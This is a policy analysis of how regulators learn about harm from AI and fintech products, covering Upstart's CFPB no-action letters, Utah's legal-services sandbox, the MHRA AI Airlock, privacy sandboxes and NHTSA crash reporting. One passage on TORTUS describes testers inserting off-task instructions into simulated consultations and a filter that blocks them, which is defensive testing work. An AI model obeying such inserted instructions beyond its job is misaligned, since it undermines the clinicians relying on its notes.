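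No results are public yet. In September 2025 the FCA promised an evaluation at the end of a roughly 12-month process, and it now expects to publish it in the first quarter of 2027. It also promised a 2026 report on good and poor practice to help financial firms adopt AI safely. Firms outside the scheme could use that report immediately if it described specific mistakes, how common they were and how testers found them. The FCA could leave the firms unnamed, as it did in 2017, but this time it would need to include their errors.

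## Two earlier American exchanges: an AI lender and legal services

Most financial sandboxes left little public evidence about harm to customers. Two American programmes that began before Utah's AI agreements gave relief in return for such evidence. A federal agency promised not to act against Upstart, an online lender, over discrimination by its software, on condition that Upstart test the software for discrimination. Utah's Supreme Court let businesses sell legal help in ways its rules had forbidden, then counted the services they sold and tracked how often their clients complained.

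### A promise to one lender

Upstart's software helps banks decide whether to lend to an applicant and at what interest rate. Lenders usually rely on the applicant's credit history. Upstart's machine-learning model also considers education and employment, which may help a recent graduate who has hardly borrowed before.

This extra information can also lead to discrimination. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other traits. A model that is not given an applicant's race may still disadvantage Black applicants, for example by favouring graduates of colleges with few Black students.

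Upstart had been running its platform since 2014 when it asked for relief. It told the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces federal consumer-finance law, that it was unsure whether it was doing enough to comply. According to Manatt's *New From the CFPB*, this uncertainty made the company wary of marketing its loans more widely and adding new products. Unlike Doctronic, which needed permission to start its business, Upstart wanted reassurance about one it already ran.

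The CFPB issued its first no-action letter to Upstart in September 2017, announcing that its staff had "no present intent to recommend" action against the company under the act. The letter applied only to the model Upstart had described in its application, and the agency stressed that it was not endorsing the model's variables. Courts and other agencies did not have to defer to the letter, so a rejected applicant could still sue.

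In return, Upstart agreed to tell the CFPB about the applications it received, how it decided which loans to approve and how it would reduce risks to consumers. It also agreed to report whether its model helped people who had struggled to get credit. Mondaq's *CFPB issues no action letter to alternative credit lending platform* notes that the letter lasted three years and rested partly on a confidential compliance plan.

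The CFPB made a firmer promise in a second letter in November 2020. While the letter was in effect, the agency would not bring an action over discrimination by the model or use its separate powers against unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. Upstart had to notify the agency before making any significant change to the model, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no action letter* (2022).

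### Two models and one set of applicants

To show what its software added, Upstart compared it with a hypothetical traditional model that used only the usual application and credit-file information and no machine learning. Upstart simulated how each model would treat its applicants, then compared approvals and interest rates.

The company also checked whether its model produced larger gaps by race, ethnicity, sex or age than the traditional model did. If so, the next step was to check whether people in different groups with the same predicted risk defaulted at the same rate. If the model predicts that 5% of borrowers in each of two groups will default, but only 3% of one group do, it is overstating that group's risk, and people in that group may be paying too much or missing out on loans.

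The CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau’s first No-Action Letter* published the main results in 2019, after 22 months of testing.

| Applicants | Approvals by Upstart's model, compared with the traditional model |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone | 27% more |
| Each race, ethnicity and sex group tested | 23–29% more |
| Credit scores of 620–660 | About twice as many |
| Under 25 | 32% more likely |
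| Incomes under $50,000 | 13% more likely |

The average interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower. The results for minority, female and older applicants showed no disparities that "require further fair lending analysis" under the compliance plan.

Upstart produced all of these figures, and the CFPB wrote that it had not replicated them. Accounts of the figures soon dropped this caveat and presented the company's simulation as a government finding. NAFCU, a trade body for credit unions, described them as the agency's own "testing results" in *CFPB publishes update on credit access*. Upstart itself introduced the 27% figure with the words "According to the CFPB".

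The results are still better evidence than most sandboxes produced, because they include a comparison and a test for a specific kind of harm. But Upstart built both its own model and the traditional model it was compared with, and almost any model would look good against a weak one. Upstart's applicants may also have been unusual, since people with short credit histories had good reason to try a lender that considered more than credit history, and a traditional model would reject many of them.

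The finding on discrimination is harder to assess. Because the compliance plan was confidential, outsiders did not know how large a disparity had to be before it required further analysis. Similar percentage increases in approval rates can also widen the gap between groups. If a traditional model approves 40% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, a 25% increase for both groups raises those rates to 50% and 25%, and the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 25.

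The published results also treat an approval as a benefit. This is reasonable for borrowers who can repay, but those who can't may end up worse off than if the lender had refused them. The CFPB's update gives no default rates.

### The model changed faster than the review

On 13 April 2022, Upstart told the CFPB that it planned to add a significant number of new variables to its model. The agency wanted time to examine them. Upstart instead asked to end the letter so that it could make changes without waiting for approval, and the CFPB agreed on 8 June.

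Upstart said it had to keep its models accurate while the economy was changing quickly, according to Orrick InfoBytes' *CFPB grants financial services company's request to end no action letter* (2022). *CFPB Terminates Upstart No-Action Letter on Request* (Manas, 2022) reports that Upstart also cited changing priorities at the agency.

Both reasons are plausible. Interest rates and household finances were changing in 2022, and a lender with an outdated model can lose a lot of money. The CFPB had also become much less enthusiastic about such letters. Its announcement described the letter as "special regulatory treatment" that had been "immunizing the lender" from charges of discrimination, and put "artificial intelligence" in quotation marks. ICBA's *CFPB terminates Upstart no-action letter* (2022) linked the decision to a change in direction at the agency, which had just opened an office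 for competition and innovation.

The agency soon ended relief for another company by terminating an order covering Payactiv, which gives workers access to their wages before payday (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB terminates Payactiv sandbox approval order*, 2022). The previous October, ninety-six organisations and individuals had criticised the order and urged the CFPB to regulate such products as credit.

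Upstart's departure suggests that it had come to value the freedom to update its software more than the letter. By then the company was well established, and its partner banks had made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion in 2021. When Upstart gave up the letter, the CFPB lost the reports that came with it but kept its ordinary investigative powers.

Any agreement over a frequently updated AI system could run into this problem. The company may leave if the regulator reviews every significant change, but without those reviews the regulator's evidence may soon be out of date. As a compromise, the regulator could let the company make changes immediately, as long as it repeats an agreed set of tests and publishes the results.

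### What other lenders could use

When Upstart announced the letter in 2017, it wrote that it hoped its monitoring would inform the CFPB's "broader work". The CFPB also expected the information to improve its understanding. CFPB staff may well have learned a lot, but other lenders received little they could use.

The 2019 results combined the effects of machine learning and the extra applicant data, so a bank that wanted to approve more young people couldn't tell whether it needed new software, new questions on its application form or both. It also couldn't copy Upstart's test for discrimination, because the compliance plan was confidential. It could mainly learn from the update that the CFPB was willing to consider such models.

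In 2022 the CFPB did issue guidance for the whole industry. Assas (2022), in *Fintech Legal Report*, describes a circular confirming that anti-discrimination law applies to AI lending models, including the duty to send a notice when a lender turns someone down or makes another adverse decision. But Upstart's published results covered approvals, prices and disparities, not the quality of those notices, so the CFPB could not have used them to decide what the circular should say.

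Outside monitoring of Upstart made more of its methods public. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart's platform quoted worse terms to a hypothetical graduate of a historically Black university than to an otherwise identical applicant from another college. Later that year, Upstart agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let Relman Colfax, a civil-rights law firm, examine its model. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024.

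Relman Colfax found lower approval rates for Black applicants and looked for an alternative model that would narrow the gap. This search was a harder test than the one the CFPB published, because a model can be fairer than a traditional one even when a still fairer model is possible. Relman Colfax and Upstart could not agree on whether such an alternative would be accurate enough. The firm explained its reasoning in its reports, so other lenders could follow the dispute and apply the same tests to their own models. No government agency gave Upstart relief in return for this monitoring, although public criticism had given the company a strong reason to agree to it.

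### Legal help from people who are not lawyers

Utah's Supreme Court, which regulates the practice of law in the state, opened its sandbox in August 2020 because it was worried about people who couldn't afford a lawyer. A study that year had found that lower-income Utahns received inadequate help, or none, with 82% of their legal needs. The court said it wanted new kinds of business to enter the market, and wrote that the profession would never "volunteer ourselves across the access-to-justice divide".

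One rule generally allows only lawyers to apply the law to another person's situation, and another prevents people who aren't lawyers from owning law firms or sharing their fees. The court could authorise a business to operate despite these rules. Its founding order, reproduced by the Utah Supreme Court Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform (2025), treated an approved business as temporarily licensed to practise law. Clients could still sue, as Doctronic's patients can.

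The court accepted that some clients would be harmed. It planned to act when evidence of harm exceeded an acceptable level, and to judge that level against the help people could actually get, which in many cases was none. The standard is sensible in principle, because a mediocre adviser may be better than none. But to apply it, the court would have needed to know how often ordinary lawyers' clients come to harm, and nobody systematically collects that information.

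The Office of Legal Services Innovation ran the sandbox and divided applicants by "innovation level". Businesses at the low level generally relied on lawyers, often under new ownership arrangements. At the moderate level, software or people without law licences could provide services with some involvement from a lawyer. At the high level, lawyers had little or no involvement. The level affected how often a business had to report, and businesses at the moderate and high levels could also expect audits.

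By March 2023 the court was relying on three sources of evidence about harm:

- Each business regularly reported the services its clients had asked for and received, what they paid, how their cases turned out and whether they had complained.
- Clients could complain to the Office directly, through a link that each business had to display prominently on its website and at any physical premises.
- Lawyers with relevant expertise audited case files from businesses that used software or people without law licences.

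The Office checked the reports each month for signs of trouble, such as poor outcomes, disproportionate costs or clients who received a different service from the one they wanted. It gave the court a detailed monthly report and published a version without the businesses' proprietary information. The Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation's *Innovation Office Monthly Report* for December 2021 recorded 33 authorised businesses, three of which had withdrawn, and two new complaints, neither involving harm.

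### Nine harm-related complaints in 76,216 services

The most recent totals run to January 2024. Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel (2025), in *An Interim Evaluation of Utah’s Legal Regulatory Sandbox*, report that businesses had provided 76,216 services and that clients had made nine complaints related to harm. The rate is therefore

9 ÷ 76,216 ≈ 0.012%, or about 1 in 8,500 services

The evaluation gives the complaint rate as "less than 0.01%" of services, which is slightly too low even if one counts only the nine complaints that involved harm. It also gives the total number of complaints as 14, but its rate of one in 4,011 services would require 19. The higher number is more plausible because the court had already counted 14 complaints in March 2023. These errors make little difference to the overall picture, and readers can find them only because the total number of services is public.

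Harm-related complaints became less frequent as the sandbox grew. *Data from Utah's Sandbox Shows Extraordinary Promise, Refutes Fears of Harm*, an early article by IAALS, the institute that conducted the evaluation, reported one for every 1,500 services, based on only two complaints. By March 2023 there had been seven complaints in just over 40,000 services, or about one in 5,700. The next 36,000 or so services produced only two more.

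The services may have become safer as businesses gained experience. But the kind of work also changed. Wills and other end-of-life planning were the most common service in most of the early months, while business, military and immigration matters dominated later. Clients may also have become less aware of the complaint system. The totals don't show which of these explanations are right.

By March 2023, about 24,000 people had received those 40,000 services, so there was one harm-related complaint for roughly every 3,400 clients. That rate is still low, but someone deciding whether to use a business would more naturally look at it than at the rate per service.

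### Why complaints undercount harm

Utah's Office of Legal Services Innovation recognised three kinds of harm. A client might get a wrong or inappropriate legal result, fail to exercise a legal right because of ignorance or bad advice, or buy a service they didn't need. Its *Office of Legal Services Innovation Update* (2022) records two complaints of the first kind and three of the second by September 2022.

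Clients have trouble noticing some of these harms. Someone who loses a right because an adviser never mentioned it may not know the right existed. A badly drafted will may cause no trouble until the client has died. People also pay advisers because they don't know the law themselves, so they struggle to tell good advice from bad.

Those who do notice may not bother to complain. According to the Utah State Bar's *Sandbox Complaint Form*, the sandbox's staff and committee don't help resolve individual complaints and may share the information in them with the business. An immigrant with an uncertain legal status could easily decide that complaining to a court-run office wasn't worth the risk.

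Nobody knows what share of harmed clients complained. If it was one in ten, the nine complaints represent 90 harms, or about one in 850 services. If it was one in 100, they represent 900 harms, or about one in 85 services. The Office could have narrowed this range by surveying former clients, since its founding order allowed market surveys and "secret shopper" tests.

The totals also don't show whether people who aren't lawyers give worse advice, which was the main concern of the sandbox's critics. Lawyers provided about 79% of the services, and the evaluation doesn't report which of the nine complaints concerned the rest. If none did, the record would favour the new providers, but if all nine did, the rate for their services would be between one in 1,500 and one in 1,800, several times the overall rate. This is a range because the evaluation's figures for services by lawyers and others add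 up to 2,000 fewer than its total.

### Audits and an incomplete evaluation

Audits test advice better than complaints do, because a lawyer can find a mistake that the client missed. The Office completed three audits, all of moderate-innovation businesses. According to Cornett and colleagues, the auditors found no "material or substantial harm to consumers" and considered the services at least satisfactory. This is encouraging, but three audits are too few to show much about 51 authorised businesses, 33 of which had reported providing services by January 2024.

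IAALS, a legal-reform institute at the University of Denver, published the evaluation. Utah's reform committee called the institute's research independent, which is only partly true. IAALS had developed the model on which Utah largely based its sandbox, and it made in-kind contributions to the Office when the sandbox began. Its researchers nevertheless described the data on quality as "extremely limited" and called for better ways of collecting it. In its own summary, *Utah Sandbox Evaluation*, IAALS is more confident and refers to "strong service quality and minimal consumer harm".

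The evaluation's biggest omission is the outcomes of clients' cases. The businesses reported this information, and the court said that the Office examined it every month. Yet the section on quality relies on complaints and three audits and includes no figures on outcomes, such as how many people facing eviction kept their homes. The Office could have published a few such figures for each type of case without naming any client. They would have shown far more about the quality of the advice than the number of complaints did.

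### Narrower entry

Applications reached 105 by February 2023, then stopped when the Office paused intake. In March the court told the Utah State Bar, the lawyers' professional body, that the results so far were "promising", but it planned changes to answer criticism from the bar and others. It moved part of the Office's work to the bar, added lawyers and members of the public to the committee that advised it, and limited new entry to businesses whose services were meant for people without legal help.

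In September 2024 the court told the Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation to resume its paused work and recommend what to do about existing participants that didn't meet the new criteria. A feedback form from the Office later listed only seven participants. One of them, Rasa Legal, which helps people clear their criminal records, had left by August 2026.

The harm data doesn't appear to have caused this retreat. The court had described every harm-related complaint as resolved to the satisfaction of everyone involved. It was more concerned that the sandbox wasn't reaching the right people. According to the interim report in the papers for the Utah Supreme Court Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform's *Full Committee Meeting* (2026), some out-of-state businesses had used the relaxed rules to market themselves without showing any specific benefit to Utahns, and no business with the new ownership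 structures had demonstrated a measurable effect on access to justice.

A business can satisfy its clients, harm very few of them and still do little for people who have no lawyer. The court could see this partly because it knew what kinds of services the businesses sold, and it could not have seen it from a count of complaints alone.

### What the reform committee proposed

The court set up its reform committee in 2025 to decide what should replace the sandbox when it closes in 2027. Some of the committee's ideas draw on the sandbox much more than others.

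The committee's proposals on community justice advocates are the most closely connected to the sandbox. Advocates are people such as social workers who train to give free, limited legal advice on subjects like housing, debt and protective orders. Several organisations had run such programmes in the sandbox. Their experience suggested that training could build on what social workers already knew, but that constant supervision by lawyers would become impossible as programmes grew. In its interim report, the committee outlined a permanent model that would limit what advocates may do, set minimum training and require annual reports from the organisations that train them.

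These lessons are useful for running a programme, but there is less evidence about results. When the committee surveyed Utah's judges and court commissioners, 92% of those who replied had never encountered an advocate.

The Utah Supreme Court Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform considered letting people who aren't lawyers own up to 49% of a law firm. By April 2026 its members had concluded that there wasn't enough evidence of a direct benefit to people who lack legal help (*Rule 5.4 Meeting Minutes*, 2026), though they did not rule out further study. The trial helped regulators decide against a change, or at least not to hurry into one.

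The proposal on AI draws much less on the sandbox. A draft dated 26 August 2026, in the papers for the Utah Supreme Court Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026), would let companies provide legal services through software, including AI, if they display certain warnings. Companies would have to tell users that the tool isn't a lawyer, that it can make mistakes, and that what they type into it isn't confidential. Under this exception, other laws would still apply, and clients would keep their right to sue.

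The sandbox never tested such a service, because the one high-innovation business the court approved withdrew before opening. The draft calls the sandbox "ahead of its time", because AI systems capable of complex legal work mostly became available in 2025 and were released directly to the public. People soon used general chatbots to write court filings, some of which cited invented cases. In one Arizona case, a person without a lawyer submitted a filing with more than 1,000 AI-generated errors of this kind.

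The committee therefore looked to other states for ideas. Texas excludes software from its definition of legal practice if the product clearly states that it is no substitute for a lawyer. Colorado has adopted a three-year policy of not prosecuting technology platforms that meet conditions such as supervision or quality checks by a lawyer. The policy resembles a no-action letter, except that any provider that meets the conditions can rely on it. In its draft, the committee had not decided whether Utah should also require a lawyer's involvement.

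The draft acknowledges that complaints to a hotline about a few businesses aren't comparable to lawsuits or disciplinary cases against thousands of lawyers, and that one can't learn much "from an absence of data or experiences". It recommends that other states design their data systems with expert help before a sandbox opens, and hire more than two people to run it.

### What a denominator made possible

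| | Upstart's no-action letters | Utah's legal-services sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who measured harm | Upstart, through its own tests | Businesses reported outcomes, clients complained and lawyers audited some files |
| What became public | One set of percentages, in 2019 | Regular counts of services and complaints |
| What stayed private | The compliance plan and the underlying results | Most information about how clients' cases turned out |
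| What rule changed | None that the published record connects to the letters | The court narrowed entry; permanent rules were still proposals in 2026 |

Utah published the total number of services, so outsiders could calculate a complaint rate, follow it over time and notice when official figures were inconsistent. They could also estimate how much harm might have gone without a complaint under different assumptions.

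The CFPB's update on Upstart gives percentage changes without the number of applicants or the share that either model approved. A 27% increase in approvals could mean that Upstart's model approved 38 out of every 100 applicants instead of 30, or 13 instead of 10, which would help far fewer people. The update also doesn't show whether its figures for smaller groups, such as applicants under 25, came from hundreds of people or hundreds of thousands.

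Utah's totals let the reform committee and others see how weak the sandbox's evidence was and argue about it using the same figures. The committee's draft exception for AI tools would not require companies to report services or complaints. If the court adopts the draft unchanged, companies could sell AI legal help throughout Utah without telling the court how many people use it.

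## Learning from AI deployers with little or no relief

The fullest public account of Upstart's lending model came from a law firm whose monitoring brought the company no relief from any government. An evaluation of relief should count only knowledge that would not have emerged without it, so it should compare the results of relief with what regulators learn in other ways. Regulators can advise companies, help them test their products, and order them to report what goes wrong.

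### Hospital tests that change no patient's care

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) opened the AI Airlock, a sandbox for medical AI, in spring 2024. A company brings a product and a question about how the rules apply to it. The MHRA and outside experts help the company design a test, which the company then runs and writes up.

Some tests take place on a computer and others in a hospital. In the hospital tests, the software works alongside doctors on real patients' data, but "its outputs were not used to make decisions about patients", according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). The companies therefore need no exemption from the rules on treating people. They pay no fee to take part, but according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort*, they must fund their own studies and find their own data.

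Companies applied despite these terms, about 40 of them during a two-week window in 2024 and 51 for the next round. The MHRA chose five for the pilot, of which four finished and one became insolvent. In interviews with the University of Nottingham, which evaluated the pilot, participants said they wanted to understand the rules and help shape them. They also reported side benefits, such as a higher public profile. One described the testing as "something we need to do anyway".

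This is evidence against the idea that companies will share information only in return for relief. But these companies wanted to sell medical products in Britain, so they had good reason to build a relationship with the regulator. A company whose product was illegal might have found advice much less attractive.

### What the pilot found

AutoMedica, one of the four companies, makes software that answers clinicians' questions. The company tested whether the software invented fewer facts when it first looked up the relevant passage in official clinical guidelines. A baseline model produced 23 invented facts in 436 answers, while AutoMedica's version produced none.

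Other developers could copy this technique, so the result is more useful than most sandbox findings. But 436 clean answers don't rule out an error rate of 0.7%, or about one in 145. The MHRA also warned that changes that reduce invented facts can increase omissions, and recommended testing for both.

Philips examined whether artificial data could stand in for real patient records. It used a language model to generate 4,000 radiology reports and had another model help judge their quality. The judging model scored some poorly written human reports inconsistently, and the MHRA worried that one model might repeat another's mistakes. The test also relied on a public hospital dataset that, according to the MHRA, had been used to train the generating model, although good practice keeps training and test data separate. Philips ran out of time to check whether its product's summaries were clinically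 accurate, so the test showed more about the limits of artificial data than about the product's safety.

OncoFlow tested ways to explain how its software reached its suggestions for cancer treatment. The software could show which facts had influenced it most, but it struggled when a patient's documents disagreed, for example when a radiology report suggested that a cancer had spread but the pathology report did not confirm it. With rare tumours, the software risked making confident suggestions without enough support. OncoFlow responded by flagging uncertain cases for a human and marking missing facts as "Not Reported" instead of guessing them. A clear explanation can help a doctor spot a mistake, but the MHRA noted that it can also encourage doctors to trust the software too much.

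The company Newton's Tree tested a dashboard for monitoring medical AI after its release at two hospitals, one in Leeds and one in Glasgow, where staff read chest X-rays with help from AI. The dashboard tracks the quality of incoming data, changes in the AI's output, and how often staff agree with the AI. Over time, the Glasgow readers agreed with the AI more often, while the rate in Leeds stayed fairly stable.

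The four Glasgow readers were all trainees, and some worked at night or early in the morning. The Leeds readers were three radiographers with more than ten years' experience and one trainee, all working ordinary hours. Newton's Tree suspected that tired, inexperienced readers were starting to defer to the software. This is plausible, but the analysis was still in progress, it covered only 180 reports, and one reader could have produced most of the change. In its summary, the MHRA described "a pattern of over-reliance", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

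The result is a problem for Utah, where a high agreement rate helps a company earn lighter review. Newton's Tree treats rising agreement as a possible warning. The rate would rise if the software improved, but also if doctors stopped checking it, so a regulator needs another measurement to tell which happened. For example, the regulator could insert a few known errors and count how many the doctors catch.

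The pilot shared an important weakness with Utah's agreements. The MHRA did not see the datasets the companies used or review their technical files. It considered this acceptable because it wanted to find gaps in the rules, not approve products. But this means outsiders mostly rely on companies' accounts of their own software.

### A note-taking tool in real consultations

The second round ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and covered seven products. Only three went through virtual and real-world testing. Experts discussed the other four in workshops, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026).

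The most informative test was of TORTUS, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. A clinician must review the draft before saving it. The product was already on the market, and its maker wanted to know how often it went beyond taking notes and produced something closer to medical advice.

The company built a system that reran real consultations in the background, without affecting the clinicians' work, and could switch two safeguards on and off. One removes statements that the conversation does not support. The other blocks user instructions to do tasks outside the software's job. An AI model judged whether each unsupported passage could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) gives the share of notes with at least one such passage.

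| Safeguards switched on | Simulated consultations | Real consultations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Instruction filter only | 42% | 30% |
| Unsupported-statement filter only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The instruction filter looked helpful in the simulations because the testers had inserted a troublesome instruction into every case. Real clinicians rarely write such instructions, and the filter had no significant effect on their notes, so the simulations overstated its benefit in practice. The unsupported-statement filter worked in both settings.

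The 20% figure is not a rate of harm. One flagged draft contained routine advice to seek help if symptoms got worse, which the clinician had not given. That could mislead someone reading the record later, but it is much less serious than an invented drug. The test also measured the software's drafts, so it does not show how many of these passages clinicians removed. The company relied on an AI judge for its main measurement, although the MHRA's pilot report had already warned about the errors of such judges.

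The MHRA concluded from the second round that human review may weaken as people come to trust a reliable product. This conclusion matters a lot for Utah, but it was based mainly on experts' comments in workshops. TORTUS did not follow individual clinicians to see whether they checked less carefully over time.

### The guidance that followed

The Airlock's reports are public and detailed, but the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page states that they are not formal guidance. The pilot produced 40 recommendations. In the second round's evaluation, participants complained most consistently that they wanted clearer guidance from the work.

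Some guidance appeared soon afterwards. In June 2026 the MHRA recommended updating its advice on when software counts as a medical device. On 29 July it published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), which covers tools like TORTUS. Under this guidance, a product that suggests diagnoses is a medical device, but one intended only to transcribe or summarise a consultation for a clinician to review is not. If the maker advertises the diagnostic feature, a disclaimer does not stop the product from counting as a medical device.

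The guidance fits what the Airlock had been studying and applies to every company that makes such a tool. But it does not mention the Airlock or cite the TORTUS results, and NHS demand for note-taking software would have been a good reason to write it anyway. It also does not obviously follow from the results. TORTUS had found that its software went beyond note-taking in a fifth of real drafts, even with both safeguards on. Under the guidance, unintended outputs do not by themselves make a product a medical device, so a tool with that record can fall outside the device rules.

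In *How to buy AVT* (2026), TORTUS tells NHS buyers that they have been "handed an assurance job that used to sit with a regulator". The company sells to those buyers and may want to persuade them that its testing is worth paying for, but the guidance does leave more of the checking to hospitals.

The Airlock also informed the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), an independent panel that the MHRA set up. The panel published its recommendations in September. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations*, the panel thought some products that their makers currently declare low-risk may need more oversight before release. It also proposed staged authorisation, in which hospitals would use a new AI model under close supervision until the model proved safe.

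The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates British learner drivers display. The panel heard from more than 12,000 people, so the Airlock was just one of many influences. The government has not yet responded formally.

Advice of this kind costs public money. The health department is funding the Airlock's next three years at £1.2 million a year, according to the MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026). The new phase, which opened in October 2026, focuses on monitoring products after release, where the Airlock has produced its most interesting findings but still lacks measurements of harm.

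### Exit reports from privacy regulators

Data-protection authorities in Britain and Norway run sandboxes that also rely mainly on advice. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office will not immediately take enforcement action over an accidental breach during the sandbox work, as long as the participant cooperates. Norway's authority, Datatilsynet, offers guidance but no exemption from data-protection law. Both publish a report when a project ends.

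Onfido, which checks people's identity by comparing their face with an official document, used the British sandbox to work out how it could lawfully study bias in its software. This problem is common because a company can't easily find out whether its software works worse for Black users without handling information about race, which the law protects strictly.

Norway's labour and welfare agency, NAV, brought a similar problem to Datatilsynet. NAV wanted a model to predict how long a person's sick leave would last. Its advisers have to decide whether to call someone on long-term leave to a meeting with their employer, and NAV hoped a prediction would help them avoid unnecessary meetings. The adviser would still make the decision.

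The project considered the use of the model separately from its training. NAV had a reasonable legal basis for using predictions to support its advisers. Its basis for training the model was much less certain, because training required data about many people who were no longer on sick leave and would gain nothing from the model. The exit report pointed to a need for clearer legislation. It also discussed how NAV could check for unfair treatment of particular groups, and the risk that advisers would rely too heavily on the predictions.

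Any public body planning to train a model on old case files could use that answer without knowing how NAV's software worked. It is hard to tell how many have done so, since an agency that redesigns a model after reading someone else's report has no reason to announce it. The answer is also mainly about the law, so it would help another agency avoid an unlawful project, but it doesn't show whether predictions lead advisers to neglect people who need help.

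### Orders to report crashes

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety agency, made crash reporting compulsory for companies that make or operate automated vehicles. Its standing order covers vehicles that drive themselves and cars with driver assistance that controls both steering and speed while a person supervises. A company must report certain crashes on public roads if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

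Companies originally had to report a serious crash within one day of learning of it. A crash counted as serious if someone died or needed hospital treatment, an airbag went off, a vehicle had to be towed, or the crash involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies reported minor crashes of self-driving vehicles every month.

NHTSA relaxed these requirements in June 2025. It extended the reporting deadline from one day to five and stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle was towed. Companies now had to report minor crashes of self-driving vehicles only if the crash caused at least $1,000 of property damage. These changes saved companies some paperwork but made it harder to compare crash counts from before and after that month.

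By mid-May 2022, companies had reported 130 crashes involving self-driving vehicles and 392 involving driver assistance. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392. It had many cars on the road, and those cars send it data, so Tesla learns about crashes that another manufacturer might never hear of. A company with worse monitoring can therefore look safer.

The reports have helped NHTSA find patterns. In October 2024 it opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after identifying four reported crashes in which the driver-assistance system was on in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian. Police investigating a single crash would have had little reason to connect it with the others. The agency did not have to offer Tesla anything in return for the reports, and the investigation covered every car with the system rather than a handful in a trial.

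The data also has well-known faults. A manufacturer and an operator may both report the same crash, so adding up the reports can count it twice. Companies do not have to report how many miles their vehicles drove, so no one can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. They can also ask NHTSA to withhold the description of a crash as confidential business information. Tesla did this extensively, leaving outsiders with a date, a place and a few tick-box answers but no account of what the car did.

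Some of these gaps can be filled. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes its mileage, and its researchers have combined this with crash reports to compare its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. Utah has not published a similar comparison of harm rates for Doctronic. But Waymo volunteered its mileage, and a company with a bad record would have less reason to do so.

A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee honesty either. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The agency found out anyway, and in 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. A threat of punishment works best when someone else, such as a witness or the police, can reveal what the company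 omitted, and a bad prescription renewal is unlikely to have outside witnesses.

### What relief can add

Advisory programs have produced more detailed lessons than mandatory reporting. A company making a note-taking tool can learn from TORTUS which safeguard to build, but it would learn very little from a redacted crash report. However, companies volunteer for advisory programs, and those in the Airlock measured errors and agreement more than injuries. Mandatory reporting covers careless companies as well as careful ones and starts from real harm, though the reports often don't explain the cause.

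The best argument for relief is that neither approach can show what happens in a use that the law forbids. NHTSA could collect crash reports about driverless taxis because some states had allowed them on the road. If every state had required a human driver, the agency would have had no driverless crashes to count. Similarly, Utah could order every company to report harm from unsupervised prescription renewals and receive no reports, because nobody could lawfully offer the service.

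Its strength depends on how much a regulator could learn while a human still made the final decision. Suppose a clinic ran renewal software in the background, as TORTUS did with its notes. Doctors would decide each request without seeing the software's answer, and researchers would then follow the patients. There are four possible results.

| Software's choice | Doctor's choice | What follow-up would show |
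| --- | --- | --- |
| Renew | Renew | Whether patients came to harm from renewals that both would have made |
| Send to a doctor | Renew | Whether the software was too cautious |
| Send to a doctor | Do not renew yet | Whether the doctor's caution was justified, in part |
| Renew | Do not renew yet | Nothing direct about the renewal the software would have made |

Only the last row lacks the result that relief would reveal. In Doctronic's early results, neither doctor endorsed about 3% of the renewals the software recommended. These cases matter most for safety, but a regulator should be reluctant to learn the outcomes by giving patients drugs that two doctors declined to endorse. An independent panel could instead review each case with the patient's full record. Its judgement would be less certain than an observed outcome but much safer to obtain.

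A background trial can also be larger. Doctronic's few hundred renewals are far short of the roughly 30,000 cases without harm needed to rule out a harm rate above 1 in 10,000. A few large clinics could reach that number more quickly because they wouldn't need new permission for software to prescribe. They would still need patients' data, privacy protection and money for follow-up.

So the argument for relief is weak for a trial like Doctronic's first phase, in which a doctor approves everything. Relief did make one difference by letting the company build a service around the software and attract patients who might have no regular doctor, and whose answers and illnesses may differ from those of a clinic's existing patients. But a telehealth company could have recruited similar people, let software prepare their renewals and left the prescribing to its doctors.

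Relief allows more to be learned once doctors no longer review every renewal. Patients who know that no doctor will read their answers may answer less carefully or more strategically. The main promised benefit, cheap and immediate access, also can't be measured properly while every renewal takes a doctor's time. A background trial would miss all of this because people behave differently when the software actually makes the decisions.

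The Tesla investigation suggests another reason to want such evidence. Tesla's drivers were supposed to supervise the system and take over when necessary, but some crashed anyway. A human and software working together may do worse than either would alone if each relies on the other. Regulators therefore can't assume that removing the human would make a system less safe, or that the software would do as well without one.

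This supports a narrower use of relief than Utah's. A company could first run its software in the background and publish the mistakes the software would have made. The software could then act on its own in a limited group of low-risk cases, and the company would have to report every serious harm and the number of cases handled. Britain's proposed staged authorisation would follow a similar sequence. The reporting duty should come from the law, not only from the company's agreement, so that it also covers competitors and does not end when the company gives up its relief.

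## Whether the programmes mainly attract business

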